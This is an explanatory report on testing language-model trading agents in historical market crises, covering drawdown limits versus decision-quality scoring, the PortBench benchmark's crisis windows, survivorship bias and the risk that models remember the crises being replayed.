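# Testing language-model trading agents in market crises: drawdown limits and decision-quality thresholds

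## Trading agents, market crises and two kinds of pass mark

A language-model trading agent uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to read market information and choose trades or portfolio weights. It does this repeatedly, so what it bought last month affects how much it loses when prices fall this month. Most tests of such agents have covered ordinary market conditions, as *PORTBENCH* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) points out. Crises are harder because prices drop fast and assets that normally move independently start to fall together, so a portfolio that looked diversified may turn out to depend on a single risk.

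Evaluators therefore replay past crises. They feed the agent market data from a period such as early 2020, in date order, and compute what its decisions would have earned. The pass mark can be a limit on losses or a minimum standard for the decisions themselves, regardless of what they earned. An agent can meet either one and fail the other.

### One decision cycle

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, PortBench, divides a trading agent's work into five stages: interpreting the market, generating buy and sell signals, setting portfolio weights, executing trades and monitoring risk. On each decision date, the model receives the last 60 trading days of prices and returns, a few economic indicators, tables showing how closely the assets have moved together, any recent news, and the current state of its portfolio.

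Suppose an agent holds 50% of its money in a share fund, 30% in bonds and 20% in cash. The share fund has lost 12% over the 60 days and the news is bad. The model rates the fund at −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, turns that rating into a sell signal, and sets new weights of 30% shares, 40% bonds and 30% cash. The system sells shares worth a fifth of the portfolio, buys the bonds and pays the trading costs. It then calculates how risky the new portfolio is and checks whether any holding has strayed too far from its intended size. If shares rebound by 15% the following week, they add 4.5% to the portfolio's value, instead of the 7.5% they would have added under the old weights. The agent begins the next cycle with the resulting portfolio.

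In PortBench, the language model handles only the first three stages, and ordinary code executes the trades and calculates the risk figures. The portfolio carries over from date to date, but the model starts each date with fresh prompts and no memory of its earlier reasoning. It also has no outside tools and no other agents to consult. Many commercial agents probably have more resources than this, so PortBench's results may not fully apply to them.

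### How far such agents are in use

Professional firms mostly don't let models trade without a person involved. The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 firms answered the detailed questions on agents. About 80% of them had deployed AI agents, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, or planned to in the coming year.

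The sample is small and the firms were reporting on themselves, but other accounts are consistent with its results. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades. Professional traders gave St. Clair (2026) a similar account in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, citing the risk of rogue agents. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports on a survey in which nearly half the firms had generative AI in production.

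In May 2026 the US brokerage Robinhood began letting retail customers connect their own AI agents to their accounts, and more than 150,000 had done so by late September. Robinhood (2026) then announced agents inside its own app that can analyse the market, build strategies and trade for the customer around the clock. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), millions of users will have access to these agents and can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. The people with the easiest access to autonomous trading agents therefore mostly have no means of stress-testing them.

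### The measures

A handful of financial terms recur in any such test.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio value (or net asset value) | The market value of all holdings plus cash | 100 shares at 50 dollars and 5,000 dollars in cash: 10,000 dollars |
| Return | The change in value over a period, as a percentage of the starting value | From 10,000 to 10,300: 3% |
| Volatility | The standard deviation of returns, usually scaled up to a year | Daily standard deviation of 1%, times the square root of 252 trading days: about 16% a year |
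| Sharpe ratio | Return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility | Return 10%, risk-free rate 4%, volatility 12%: 6 / 12 = 0.5 |
| Value at risk (VaR) | The loss that a portfolio exceeds on only a stated small share of days | A one-day 95% VaR of 2% on 10,000 dollars: losses above 200 dollars on about one day in twenty |
| Rebalancing | Trading back to the intended weights after prices have shifted them | Target half shares, half bonds; shares grow from 5,000 to 6,000 while bonds stay at 5,000: move 500 from shares to bonds |
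| Maximum drawdown | The largest percentage fall from an earlier peak within a period | 10,000, then 12,000, then 9,000, then 11,000: a fall of 3,000 from 12,000, or 25% |

The portfolio in the drawdown example finishes 10% up, which looks healthy, but at one point its owner had lost a quarter of the money shown on the previous statement. Many investors sell at such moments, and some have to. This is the main reason to measure drawdown as well as final return in a stress test.

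Two of the other measures, VaR and the Sharpe ratio, can be misleading in a crisis. PortBench calculates VaR from the recent past, so a couple of calm months will produce a low figure even just before a crash. The Sharpe ratio improves with higher volatility when returns are below the risk-free rate. If a portfolio loses 10% in a year when the risk-free rate is 4%, its Sharpe ratio is −0.7 with volatility of 20% but −0.35 with volatility of 40%. PortBench's results include likely examples of this problem. In the later of its two versions, five of the ten models had a higher Sharpe ratio in 2022 when instructed to invest aggressively than when instructed to invest conservatively, but four of those five had lower returns and deeper drawdowns under the aggressive instructions.

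### Three questions in one

A stress test should establish, before real money is at stake, whether an agent would behave acceptably in a crisis. "Acceptably" covers at least three questions that need different evidence.

- Did the agent lose too much? Answering this takes a loss limit and a record of prices.
- Did it decide badly? This takes some standard of what a good decision would have been, which is a matter of judgement and open to dispute.
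- Did it decide worse than usual? This takes a second test in a calmer period, since nobody can see a decline from the crisis alone.

The answers to these questions can differ. An agent that keeps 80% of its money in cryptocurrency in all conditions will lose too much in a crypto crash. Its decisions are bad for almost any client, but no worse than usual. Another agent might score 0.80 for its decisions in normal times and 0.65 in a crisis, so its decisions have deteriorated but still meet a pass mark of 0.60. A third might hold exactly the cautious mix its client asked for and still lose more than the client can bear, because everything in the mix fell at once. An evaluator who reports only that an agent "failed under stress" doesn't say which of these happened, and each needs a different remedy. The first agent needs tighter limits, the second needs watching, and the third may need no change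 if its client sets a more realistic loss limit.

### The lucky gambler and the unlucky planner

The first two questions each have a pass mark. A *drawdown gate* fails any agent whose maximum drawdown exceeds a set tolerance in any of the crises tested. A *decision-quality threshold* sets a minimum score for the agent's decisions, and the evaluator scores them against a reference decision, not by profit or loss.

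A hypothetical client fits PortBench's conservative profile: at most 40% in shares and cryptocurrency together, at least 40% in bonds and cash, and a tolerance for drawdowns of up to 10%. An agent ignores the limits and puts half the client's money into a single cryptocurrency and the rest into cash. On the information available, the coin has a one-in-three chance of halving and a two-in-three chance of rising by 20%. The expected loss is about 3% of the money staked, which makes this a poor bet even for someone who enjoys risk, and this client has a one-in-three chance of losing a quarter of the portfolio. The coin happens to rise, so the portfolio gains 10% and the agent passes the drawdown gate.

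A second agent keeps to the brief, with 40% in a broad share fund and 60% in government bonds. For months the bonds have tended to rise when shares fell, so the mix looks well hedged. Then unexpected inflation causes shares to drop 25% and bonds 5%. The portfolio falls 13%, and the agent fails.

On these odds, the gambler would pass the gate two times out of three. Testing on more crises would eventually expose it, since bad bets lose on average, but only a few past crises are available. A decision-quality threshold would catch the gambler the first time if the reference is sound.

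Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named the field of decision analysis, set out this distinction in *Decision Analysis* (1966), long before language models. He defined a good decision as one that follows logically from the decision-maker's uncertainties, values and preferences, and a good outcome as one that the decision-maker wanted. People make good decisions in the hope of good outcomes, but they cannot guarantee them without knowing the future. A fair test of a trading agent must therefore judge each decision using only what was knowable on the day.

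People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave undergraduates descriptions of risky choices and their results. In one case, a surgeon decided to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Some participants read that the patient recovered, and others that the patient died. The result should have made no difference, because participants had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. But they rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, and did the same for gambles with money. Most of those asked agreed that outcomes *should* not count, even though outcomes had affected their ratings. A person reviewing an agent's trades from March 2020 knows what happened in April and can make the same error, so it would be sensible to score the decisions before looking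 at the returns.

Outcomes still matter. Baron and Hershey's participants were wrong to let outcomes affect their judgments because they already had all the relevant information, which evaluators of trading agents seldom have. The reference decision may rest on little more than a rule of thumb, such as the assumption that assets that have risen lately will keep rising. If agents that follow the reference closely keep losing heavily, the most likely cause is a bad reference. The client also bears the loss, however well reasoned the decisions were. A drawdown gate has the advantage of not needing a theory of good investing. It seems best to treat the two pass marks as evidence about different things, each with its own sources of error.

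### PortBench and its two versions

The first version of PortBench, by Zhao and colleagues, is a useful case because it defines both kinds of pass mark over the same crises. Its data run from January 2015 to December 2025 and cover 183 market series in six asset classes: 126 in equities, 16 in commodities, 15 in bonds, 12 in cryptocurrency, 10 in real estate and 4 in cash equivalents. The benchmark tests each model in 2024, as the normal period, and in three crises: the 2015 China shock, the 2020 COVID crash and the 2022 crypto collapse. Each model runs through every period three times, with instructions for a conservative, a balanced and an aggressive investor. The cap on shares and cryptocurrency is 40%, 65% and 90% respectively. The drawdown gate applies each profile's own tolerance, and a composite score called CEPS summarises decision quality across the five stages.

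A separate part of the benchmark consists of 6,269 written questions on finance. In the first version, the correlation between the models' rankings on these questions and their rankings on CEPS was −0.32. With only ten models, that result is compatible with no relationship, but hardly with a strong positive one. The written questions therefore look like a poor substitute for running the agent.

The first version of the paper dates from May 2026 and the revision from October 2026, and they differ enough that their numbers should not be mixed. In May, Zhao and colleagues compared a model's portfolio weights with the best allocation *in hindsight*, calculated from returns that had not yet happened on the decision date. In October they replaced this with a reference that uses only past returns, which is much closer to Howard's idea of a good decision. The May version reported that models failed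 to beat an equal-weight portfolio, which spreads the money evenly over the eligible assets, in 27 of 30 combinations of model and investor profile in 2024. The October version reported failure in 55 of 120 evaluations across all four periods. The May abstract alone therefore gives a gloomier view of these models than the later paper supports.

Both versions test Chinese models from the first half of 2026: two from DeepSeek, three from Alibaba's Qwen series, two of ByteDance's Doubao models, and one each from Zhipu (GLM-5.1), Tencent (Hunyuan3-Preview) and Moonshot (Kimi-K2.6). They include neither the strongest models of December 2026 nor any model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies whose models Robinhood is offering its customers, so PortBench's scores are a weak guide to how those customers' agents would perform in a crash. Its methods are easier to apply to other models, but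 Zhao and colleagues advise against live trading on a model's allocations without rigorous human oversight, and write that passing their drawdown gate "does not certify safety in real-world use".

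## Choosing the crises: what 2015, 2020 and 2022 can test

An evaluator who chooses a past market crisis as the test period, or *stress window*, also chooses which skills the agent will need. US government bonds protected investors in 2015, failed to do so for about ten days in March 2020, and lost money along with shares for much of 2022. An agent that moves into bonds whenever shares fall would therefore look prudent in 2015 and careless in 2022. Qu and Chen (2026) point out in *CLQT*, a benchmark for portfolio-managing agents, that the market's path is the main influence on the return in any single period.

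The dates matter almost as much as the crisis. In PortBench's October version, Zhao and colleagues use these:

| Window | First day | Last day | Decisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| China shock | 1 August 2015 | 29 February 2016 | 30, weekly |
| COVID crash | 1 February 2020 | 31 May 2020 | 17, weekly |
| 2022 decline | 1 May 2022 | 31 December 2022 | 35, weekly |
| Normal period | 1 January 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 11, monthly |

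### 2015–16: a shock from abroad

Chinese share prices more than doubled in the year to June 2015, and many investors had bought with borrowed money. The Shanghai Composite, the main index of mainland shares, closed at a peak of 5,166 on 12 June. Regulators were already restricting the borrowing. When prices slipped, lenders demanded more collateral, investors had to sell shares to raise it, and the index fell 32% by 8 July. By then about half of the companies on the mainland exchanges had suspended trading in their shares, so many holders could not sell.

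The trouble spread abroad in August. On the 11th the People's Bank of China set the yuan's daily reference rate 1.9% lower against the dollar, and two more cuts took the total above 4%. Many investors took the cuts as a sign that China's economy was weaker than it looked. On Monday 24 August the Shanghai index fell 8.5%, and US markets opened in disorder a few hours later.

The S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, closed down 3.9% that day, a bad but not extraordinary fall. The first half hour was much worse. US exchanges pause trading in a security for five minutes when its price moves too far too fast, and the Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 such pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like a single share, were affected most. Dealers could not work out what the funds were worth because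 so many of the underlying shares were paused. Some broad funds briefly traded a third or more below their previous close, although the shares inside them had fallen much less. Anyone who sold at those prices took a loss that they would mostly have avoided by waiting until the afternoon.

A second fall came in January. On the 4th, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused the market for 15 minutes when a leading index moved 5% in either direction and closed it for the day at 7%. The breaker closed the market that same day. It did so again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the opening, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before the halt could trap them. Regulators suspended it that evening. The Shanghai index reached its lowest close on 28 January, 49% below the June peak, and the S&P 500 reached its low on 11 February. US shares were back at record highs by July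 2016, while the Shanghai index remained far below its peak.

For a holder of US assets, this was a moderate crisis. The largest fall in the S&P 500 within PortBench's window was about 13%. The yield on ten-year US Treasuries dropped from 2.2% to 1.7% over the window, so their prices rose, as investors expect in a crisis. The period is a reasonable test of whether an agent detects danger that starts in a foreign market, and whether it avoids panic selling through two falls with a rally in between. An agent that sold everything in late August and bought back in November would have lost money in both falls.

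PortBench can test only part of this. Its window starts on 1 August, when the Shanghai index had already fallen 29% from its peak, so the collapse of the borrowing boom is over before the agent makes its first decision. The assets are also mainly US-listed. *PortBench Market Base Dataset* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) describes the equity series as broad-market, sector, factor and international ETFs from Yahoo Finance, and the October paper also mentions individual US companies such as Nvidia. An agent can invest in China through an international fund, but it never has to deal with a mainland share that has stopped trading. The name "China shock" is therefore slightly misleading, because the window mostly tests how an agent handles the effects on US-listed assets.

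Although Bitcoin existed in 2015, the agent also can't buy cryptocurrency in this window, because PortBench's crypto series begin between 2017 and 2020. A pass here is therefore no evidence that a conservative agent would keep its crypto exposure safe.

### 2020: a crash, a rebound and a negative price

The S&P 500 closed at a record on 19 February 2020 and had fallen 34% by 23 March, as the coronavirus spread and governments closed much of the economy. US exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on four days. The index fell 12% on 16 March alone. It recovered almost as fast, gaining 36% from its low by the end of May and setting a new record in August.

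Treasuries rose at first, as they had in 2015, and the ten-year yield fell to 0.54% on 9 March. Then companies, funds and foreign governments all needed cash at once and sold Treasuries, which were usually the easiest asset to sell. The yield climbed to 1.18% by 18 March, so Treasuries were losing value while shares were still crashing. Dealers struggled to handle the volume. Gold fell too, and some bond ETFs traded several per cent below the stated value of their holdings. The Federal Reserve ended the strain by buying more than a trillion dollars of Treasuries within about a month.

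An agent would have found this reversal hard to see in PortBench's correlation tables, because they are calculated from 60 days of data and ten unusual days make up only a sixth of that. Other inputs react faster. In Zhao and colleagues' example for March 2020, the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for US shares, stands at 43, against 13 in their example for March 2024. The extra yield on risky company debt has risen from 3.3 to 7.3 percentage points. A good agent would treat those figures as a reason to distrust the correlation table.

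Oil demand had collapsed by April 2020, and storage was nearly full in Oklahoma, where the main US oil contract requires delivery. On 20 April, a day before the May contract expired, holders who could not take delivery paid others to take their contracts, and the price settled at minus 37.63 dollars a barrel. Some trading software could not handle negative prices. Customers of the broker Interactive Brokers could not enter orders below zero or see the correct values of their positions, and the firm lost about 104 million dollars covering their losses.

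PortBench's commodity series include USO, a large US oil fund. Its shares fell by about 11% that day and 25% the next, but a fund share cannot go below zero. A replay through this fund would therefore test whether the agent was holding too much oil. To test whether the agent's code can handle a negative price, an evaluator must either use the futures contract itself or insert a negative price into the data, which takes a few minutes.

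The 2020 results depend heavily on the end date. The S&P 500 lost only about 6% from PortBench's first day to its last, because the window includes two months of recovery. If the window had ended on 23 March, the loss would have been 31%. Maximum drawdown is 34% either way, but because of the recovery, final return and the Sharpe ratio are higher for agents that kept their shares or bought more. In the October results, instructions to invest aggressively instead of conservatively raised total return for all ten models in 2020 and lowered it for nine of the ten in 2022. The higher 2020 returns are therefore not evidence that the bolder portfolios were better decisions.

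The 2020 crash is a good test of how quickly an agent reacts, but an agent that trades weekly makes only about five decisions between the peak and the low. Its holdings in mid-February probably matter more than anything it does later. The second half of the window tests whether an agent that has cut its market exposure will raise it again, which long-term investors need as much as caution.

### 2022: shares, bonds and crypto fall together

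Inflation in the United States reached 9.1% in June 2022. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in March to between 4.25% and 4.5% in December, which reduced the value of most financial assets. The S&P 500 fell 25% from its January peak to its October low and did not regain that peak until January 2024. The Bloomberg US Aggregate, the standard index of US investment-grade bonds, lost 13% in its worst year since records began in 1976. Investors who held bonds to offset losses on shares therefore lost money on both. In Britain, government bonds fell so fast in September that the Bank of England bought them to stop forced selling by pension funds.

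Cryptocurrency also had failures of its own. TerraUSD was a "stablecoin", a token meant to stay at one dollar, and it relied on a promise that holders could always swap it for a dollar's worth of a sister coin, LUNA. In May, holders lost confidence and swapped in huge numbers. The system created new LUNA to pay them, which drove down LUNA's price, so each further swap required even more new coins. LUNA fell from about 80 dollars to a small fraction of a cent in about a week. The two coins together had been worth some 40 billion dollars.

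The losses then spread through firms that had lent to one another. The crypto lender Celsius stopped withdrawals on 12 June and filed for bankruptcy a month later. A court ordered the liquidation of the hedge fund Three Arrows Capital, and another lender, Voyager, failed in July. In November, customers of FTX, one of the largest exchanges, tried to withdraw their money and found that the exchange did not have it. FTX halted withdrawals on the 8th and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. Its token, FTT, lost around 90% of its value in those few days. Bitcoin survived but fell 56% between the end of April and the end of the year.

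Of the three periods, 2022 is the most useful for testing whether an agent can cope when its usual hedge fails, and whether it can endure a slow decline without repeatedly buying too early. In the October version, 23 of 30 combinations of model and investor profile had a higher Sharpe ratio than the equal-weight portfolio in 2020, but none did in 2022. An evaluator who tested only one of these periods would have reached a confident conclusion that was wrong for the other.

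PortBench's window starts on 1 May, though, after much of the loss had already occurred. The table shows how much this matters for a hypothetical portfolio that satisfies the conservative profile and is held without trading. The results include share dividends and bond interest, and assume that cash earns nothing.

| Holding | Weight | Return, all of 2022 | Return, May–December |
|---|---|---|---|
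| US shares (S&P 500) | 35% | −18% | −6% |
| US bonds (Bloomberg Aggregate) | 40% | −13% | −4% |
| Bitcoin | 5% | −64% | −56% |
| Cash | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Whole portfolio** | **100%** | **about −15%** | **about −7%** |

The portfolio easily breaks the client's 10% drawdown limit over the calendar year, while its loss from the start to the end of PortBench's window is well within the limit. Shares and bonds rallied in the summer and then fell together until October, so the worst drawdown within the window is larger than 7%, and the window still contains a serious test of a failed hedge. But the window leaves out the first and largest part of the bond market's losses, when an agent had the least warning.

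In May, Zhao and colleagues called this window the "2022 Crypto Collapse". The October version calls it the "2022 Market Decline", which is better because the old name encouraged a doubtful explanation of the results. In the May version, six of the ten models broke the conservative drawdown limit, all in this window. On the project page, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to small crypto holdings that led to double-digit losses for the whole portfolio. They report that crypto assets lost 50–70%, so a 5% holding would cost the portfolio only 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points. To lose 10% through crypto alone, an agent would need between 14% and 20% of its money there. Either the crypto positions were not small, or shares and bonds caused much of the loss. An evaluator can find out by splitting each drawdown by asset class, and should do so before recommending a tighter crypto limit.

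### Failed assets and survivorship

A dataset assembled today tends to leave out assets that no longer exist. This is *survivorship bias*, and it is most harmful in the periods that a stress test covers. If a replay of 2022 offers only coins still traded in 2026, the agent cannot buy the ones that went to zero. It may then look careful only because the worst options are missing from the dataset.

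Zhao and colleagues name several of PortBench's cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin, Ether, Solana, XRP and Avalanche, but not LUNA or FTT, and neither version of the paper prints a full list. Anyone who intends to rely on the 2022 window should search for both in the data file, which has a column for each asset and field, named by asset class and ticker. A column called LUNA may hold a replacement coin that Terra's backers launched under that name in late May 2022, when the original became Luna Classic. If the series begins on 28 May 2022, it leaves out the collapse.

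The omission would matter even for a cautious agent. In the portfolio above, the 5% in Bitcoin lost 2.8 percentage points of the portfolio's value between May and December. The same 5% in LUNA would have lost all 5 points, half the client's tolerance, within about a week. Surviving coins can fall almost as far. Ether lost about 94% during 2018, but it later recovered, so an agent that had learned from surviving assets to "buy the dip" would have made money on Ether and lost everything it put into LUNA.

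Shares have a similar problem. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic were all in the S&P 500 at the start of 2023 and had all failed by May, so a replay of that spring's banking crisis with today's index members would leave out the banks that failed. Including later winners also introduces bias. Nvidia is an obvious choice for a list drawn up in 2026 but was much less obvious in August 2015, so including it gives an agent an opportunity that few investors would have picked out at the time. Broad ETFs suffer less from these biases because a fund's price includes the losses on companies that failed while it held them. But funds can disappear too. US exchanges halted trading in the main Russian share ETFs in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and their managers later wound them up.

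The remedy is to give the agent the list of assets as it stood on each decision date. *OpenPM-Bench*, a dataset for testing language-model portfolio managers, does this for the S&P 500 between 19 February and 1 May 2026. It covers 508 companies, a few more than the index holds at any one time, because it keeps those that joined or left. Some public crypto datasets also keep contracts that exchanges have since withdrawn. PortBench's October version is a partial remedy. The agent can invest in 98 of the 183 series, and the eligible list changes with the date so that the agent can't buy an asset before its data begin, but assets that were never in the file are still missing.

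### What a daily closing price leaves out

PortBench executes trades at closing prices and charges fixed costs. On 24 August 2015, an agent selling a broad US fund would therefore have received roughly the afternoon price, 4% below Friday's, rather than the lower morning price. This assumption is fair for an agent that trades once a week near the close, but not for one with standing orders to sell when a price falls below a set level, because those orders would have gone through at the morning's lows. *OpenPM-Bench* uses prices at five-minute intervals, which would show a fall like that morning's. A simpler option is to use PortBench's own files, which record each day's high and low for shares. An evaluator could run the test with sales at the close, then again with sales at the day's low, and see whether the verdict changes.

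The replay also leaves out weekends and pauses. TerraUSD first fell below its one-dollar peg on a Saturday, and Celsius froze withdrawals on a Sunday. According to the May version, Zhao and colleagues align all prices to business days, so the agent learns of both events on the following Monday at the earliest. With weekly decisions, nearly all of LUNA's fall happens between one decision and the next, as does most of FTX's. The replay can show whether the agent held too much of a dangerous asset beforehand, but it is a poor test of whether the agent would have reacted well.

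The May version's treatment of gaps is also worth checking. It fills gaps of up to five trading days with the last known price, a common practice that is harmless around public holidays. But when an exchange halts an asset because its price is collapsing, this rule can produce a week of constant prices, and the agent may treat the worst holding in its portfolio as the least volatile.

Finally, an asset's price doesn't show whether its owner could have sold it. Bitcoin had a price throughout November 2022, but a customer who held Bitcoin at FTX could not get at it. The replay would let that customer sell on 9 November for a small fee. The same problem can affect an ordinary brokerage account. Robinhood's service was out for the whole of 2 March 2020, when the S&P 500 rose by 4.6%. An evaluator can roughly imitate this by refusing the agent's orders for a randomly chosen asset or on a randomly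 chosen date.

### Choosing windows for a particular agent

In the May version, Zhao and colleagues classify their three windows by cause, as driven by liquidity, a pandemic and monetary tightening. The variety helps, since three windows of the same kind would test little more than one would. But the cause of a crisis doesn't affect the agent's portfolio directly, so classifying crises by speed, by whether safe assets held up, and by whether prices soon recovered seems more useful for choosing tests. The three windows complement each other fairly well on these criteria. The most obvious gap is a crash that is over within days, which an agent that trades daily should face.

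The evaluator should also run the agent through a calm period to see what it usually holds, then look for crises that would hurt that portfolio. In the October version, the model Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro held 82 securities on 1 November 2024 under balanced instructions, but the pair that contributed most to its risk was Nvidia and Broadcom, two chip companies whose shares tend to move together. A natural test for that portfolio is 27 January 2025, when both fell by about 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable, low-cost model. None of PortBench's windows includes that date.

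*Reverse stress testing* makes this search systematic. An ordinary stress test starts with a crisis and calculates the loss. A reverse test starts with the loss that would count as failure and works out which events could cause it. UK regulators have required banks and larger investment firms to do this since 2010. For the conservative portfolio above, suppose shares fall by *s* per cent, bonds by *b* and the coin by *c*. Ignoring trades along the way, the portfolio reaches its limit when

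0.35*s* + 0.40*b* + 0.05*c* = 10.

If only shares fall, they must fall by 29%. If shares and bonds fall equally, 13% is enough. If the coin goes to zero, a fall of less than 7% in both shares and bonds is enough. The evaluator then asks which of these combinations are plausible and whether any has happened before. Shares fell by more than 29% in early 2020. Shares and bonds each lost at least 13% over the full year of 2022, which is a strong argument for starting that window in January. May 2022 is the obvious source for a coin that became worthless, provided the data include such a coin.

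The method is limited because its weights come from a normal day, and an agent may change them as a crisis develops, for better or worse, so the replay is still necessary. Some dangerous combinations have also never happened. *Market whipsaw spurs calls to rethink buy-side stress-testing* reports that after tariff announcements shook markets, risk specialists at investment firms called for stress tests that go beyond traditional assumptions. One of them said, "We live in times where we see things we have never seen before." A stress test should probably include past crises at a minimum, plus a few invented ones.

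Whichever crises the evaluator chooses, they should write down the windows, assets and investor instructions before seeing any results. If an agent fails three of eight candidate crises, a report on only the other five could be accurate and still mislead its readers. The evaluator might also be tempted to pick favorable dates, since small changes can alter the measured loss, as the two versions of the 2022 loss show.

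A mechanical rule for the dates removes some of this freedom, but it can date a crisis late or miss it. PortBench's May version, which uses such a rule to label market conditions in its written questions, defines a crisis as starting when an asset class is more than 15% below its peak of the past 252 trading days. Applied to the S&P 500, this rule would start the 2020 crisis on 9 March, when more than half of the fall was already over, and the 2022 crisis on 9 May. There would be no crisis in 2015–16, because the index never closed more than 14.2% below its peak. It might be better to use such a rule to identify crises and then start each window two or three months before the trigger, so that the agent enters the crisis with a portfolio it chose in ordinary conditions, as it would in real trading.

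The calm period needs the same scrutiny. PortBench's normal year, 2024, includes 5 August, when Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4% in a day and the VIX briefly passed 65. Prices recovered so quickly that the fall would barely have affected an agent making monthly decisions, but a daily agent's results for the year would have included a small crisis.

### Later shocks worth adding

Several later shocks would fill gaps in the set, and a model is less likely to have learned about them in training. PortBench's data run to the end of 2025, so an evaluator could add the first two shocks without collecting new prices.

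In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most US imports. The S&P 500 fell 10.5% in two days, then rose 9.5% on 9 April after he paused most of them. By late June it was at a record. Treasuries cushioned losses for a couple of days, but then the ten-year yield jumped from 4.0% to 4.5% in a week while the dollar also fell. This episode tests much the same abilities as March 2020, but it moved faster, and an agent that trades weekly could easily sell after the fall and miss the rebound.

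The shock of 10 October 2025 hit crypto hardest. After President Trump threatened China with further tariffs, exchanges forcibly closed more than 19 billion dollars of bets made with borrowed money within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Much of this happened after the US share market had closed for the weekend. USDe, a dollar-linked token, traded as low as 65 cents on Binance while staying near a dollar elsewhere. An agent that relied on a single source of prices could have sold a sound asset for about a third less than its value.

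On 30 January 2026, shortly after record highs, gold fell by about 9% and silver by more than a quarter. Agents that follow recent trends would probably have held a lot of both, and many investors consider gold a safe asset. For US shares, *OpenPM-Bench* provides a ready-made test period from February to May 2026 with the correct index members.

| Crisis | Ability tested | Blind spot in a daily price replay |
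|---|---|---|
| China shock, 2015–16 | Noticing danger from abroad; holding steady through two separate falls | Suspended mainland shares; mispriced funds on the morning of 24 August; no crypto in PortBench's data |
| COVID crash, 2020 | Limiting losses at speed; buying back in; distrusting a hedge that has just stopped working | Strain in bond trading; broker outages; the negative oil price, if the data contain only funds |
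| Market decline, 2022 | Coping when bonds and shares fall together; patience in a long decline | Coins that went to zero; frozen withdrawals; losses from January to April, if the window opens in May |
| Tariff shock, April 2025 | Avoiding a panic sale just before a rebound | Swings within the day; anything between two weekly decisions |
| Crypto liquidations, October 2025 | Checking a suspicious price against other sources | Price differences between exchanges; forced closure of positions |
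| Gold and silver, January 2026 | Limiting a popular position after a long rise | Price gaps during the day; forced sales by investors who had borrowed |

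## Replaying a crisis the model may remember

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its *training cutoff*. For a model released in 2026, that text includes years of commentary on the crises that evaluators want to replay. It records that US shares reached their low on 23 March 2020 and that FTX collapsed in November 2022. If the agent buys shares on 23 March in a replay, the evaluator can't tell whether the decision came from good judgment or from memory of the rebound. Researchers call this problem *contamination*.

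Memorization is probably worst for famous crises. Journalists, economists and investors have retold March 2020 thousands of times, usually with the date of the low, while hardly anyone has written about an ordinary week in 2017. Retrospectives also focus on the facts that would help a trader most, such as which exchange failed and when prices turned. The asset names and news in PortBench's inputs also give the model many clues to the date. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their historical windows can overlap with the models' training data.

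### How much models remember, and whether it pays

The most direct test is to ask a model for old prices without giving it any data, as Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu did in *The Memorization Problem* (2025). They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500 on each of 8,488 trading days since 1990, and asked similar questions about economic figures and undated front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal. The model's training data end in October 2023, so it could only guess about later dates.

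| What GPT-4o had to recall | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.6% | 16.9% |
| Direction of the S&P 500's daily move, share correct | 81% | 46% |
| US unemployment rate, average error in percentage points | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Year of a day's headlines, share correct | 98% | 29% |
| Exact date of a day's headlines, share correct | 47% | 8% |

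Their VIX result matters more for stress tests. Over the ten years before the cutoff, which include all three of PortBench's crises, GPT-4o's answers for the month-end VIX were off by only 0.3% on average. A model that can recall the index this accurately could probably work out the month from the VIX figure in its prompt.

A model may know past prices without using them to trade. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined whether this knowledge affects profits. They ran five published trading agents, all based on GPT-4o, on Nasdaq-100 shares from April to September 2021, before the model's training cutoff, and from July to December 2024, after it. The market rose by 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

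The drop is large, but memory may not explain all of it. The comparison covers one model and two half-years, which are matched only on the market's total return. The second half-year included the sharp market fall of 5 August 2024, and different shares led the market in the two periods. Some designers may also have tuned their agents on data from around 2021.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues is better controlled because it changes only what the model has learned. They trained two small models further on data about 30 large US companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which the data covered. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. But the extra training made the models worse at forecasting data that neither had seen, where accuracy fell by about a fifth.

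Economic forecasts show a similar gap. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation were comparable to those from standard methods when the prompt told it to forecast as if from a past date. When it had to forecast inflation in real time, its answers were largely inaccurate and out of date.

### Hiding names and dates

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to disregard events after a set date, but this doesn't work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to disregard everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in each quarter. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% afterwards. For the few quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time.

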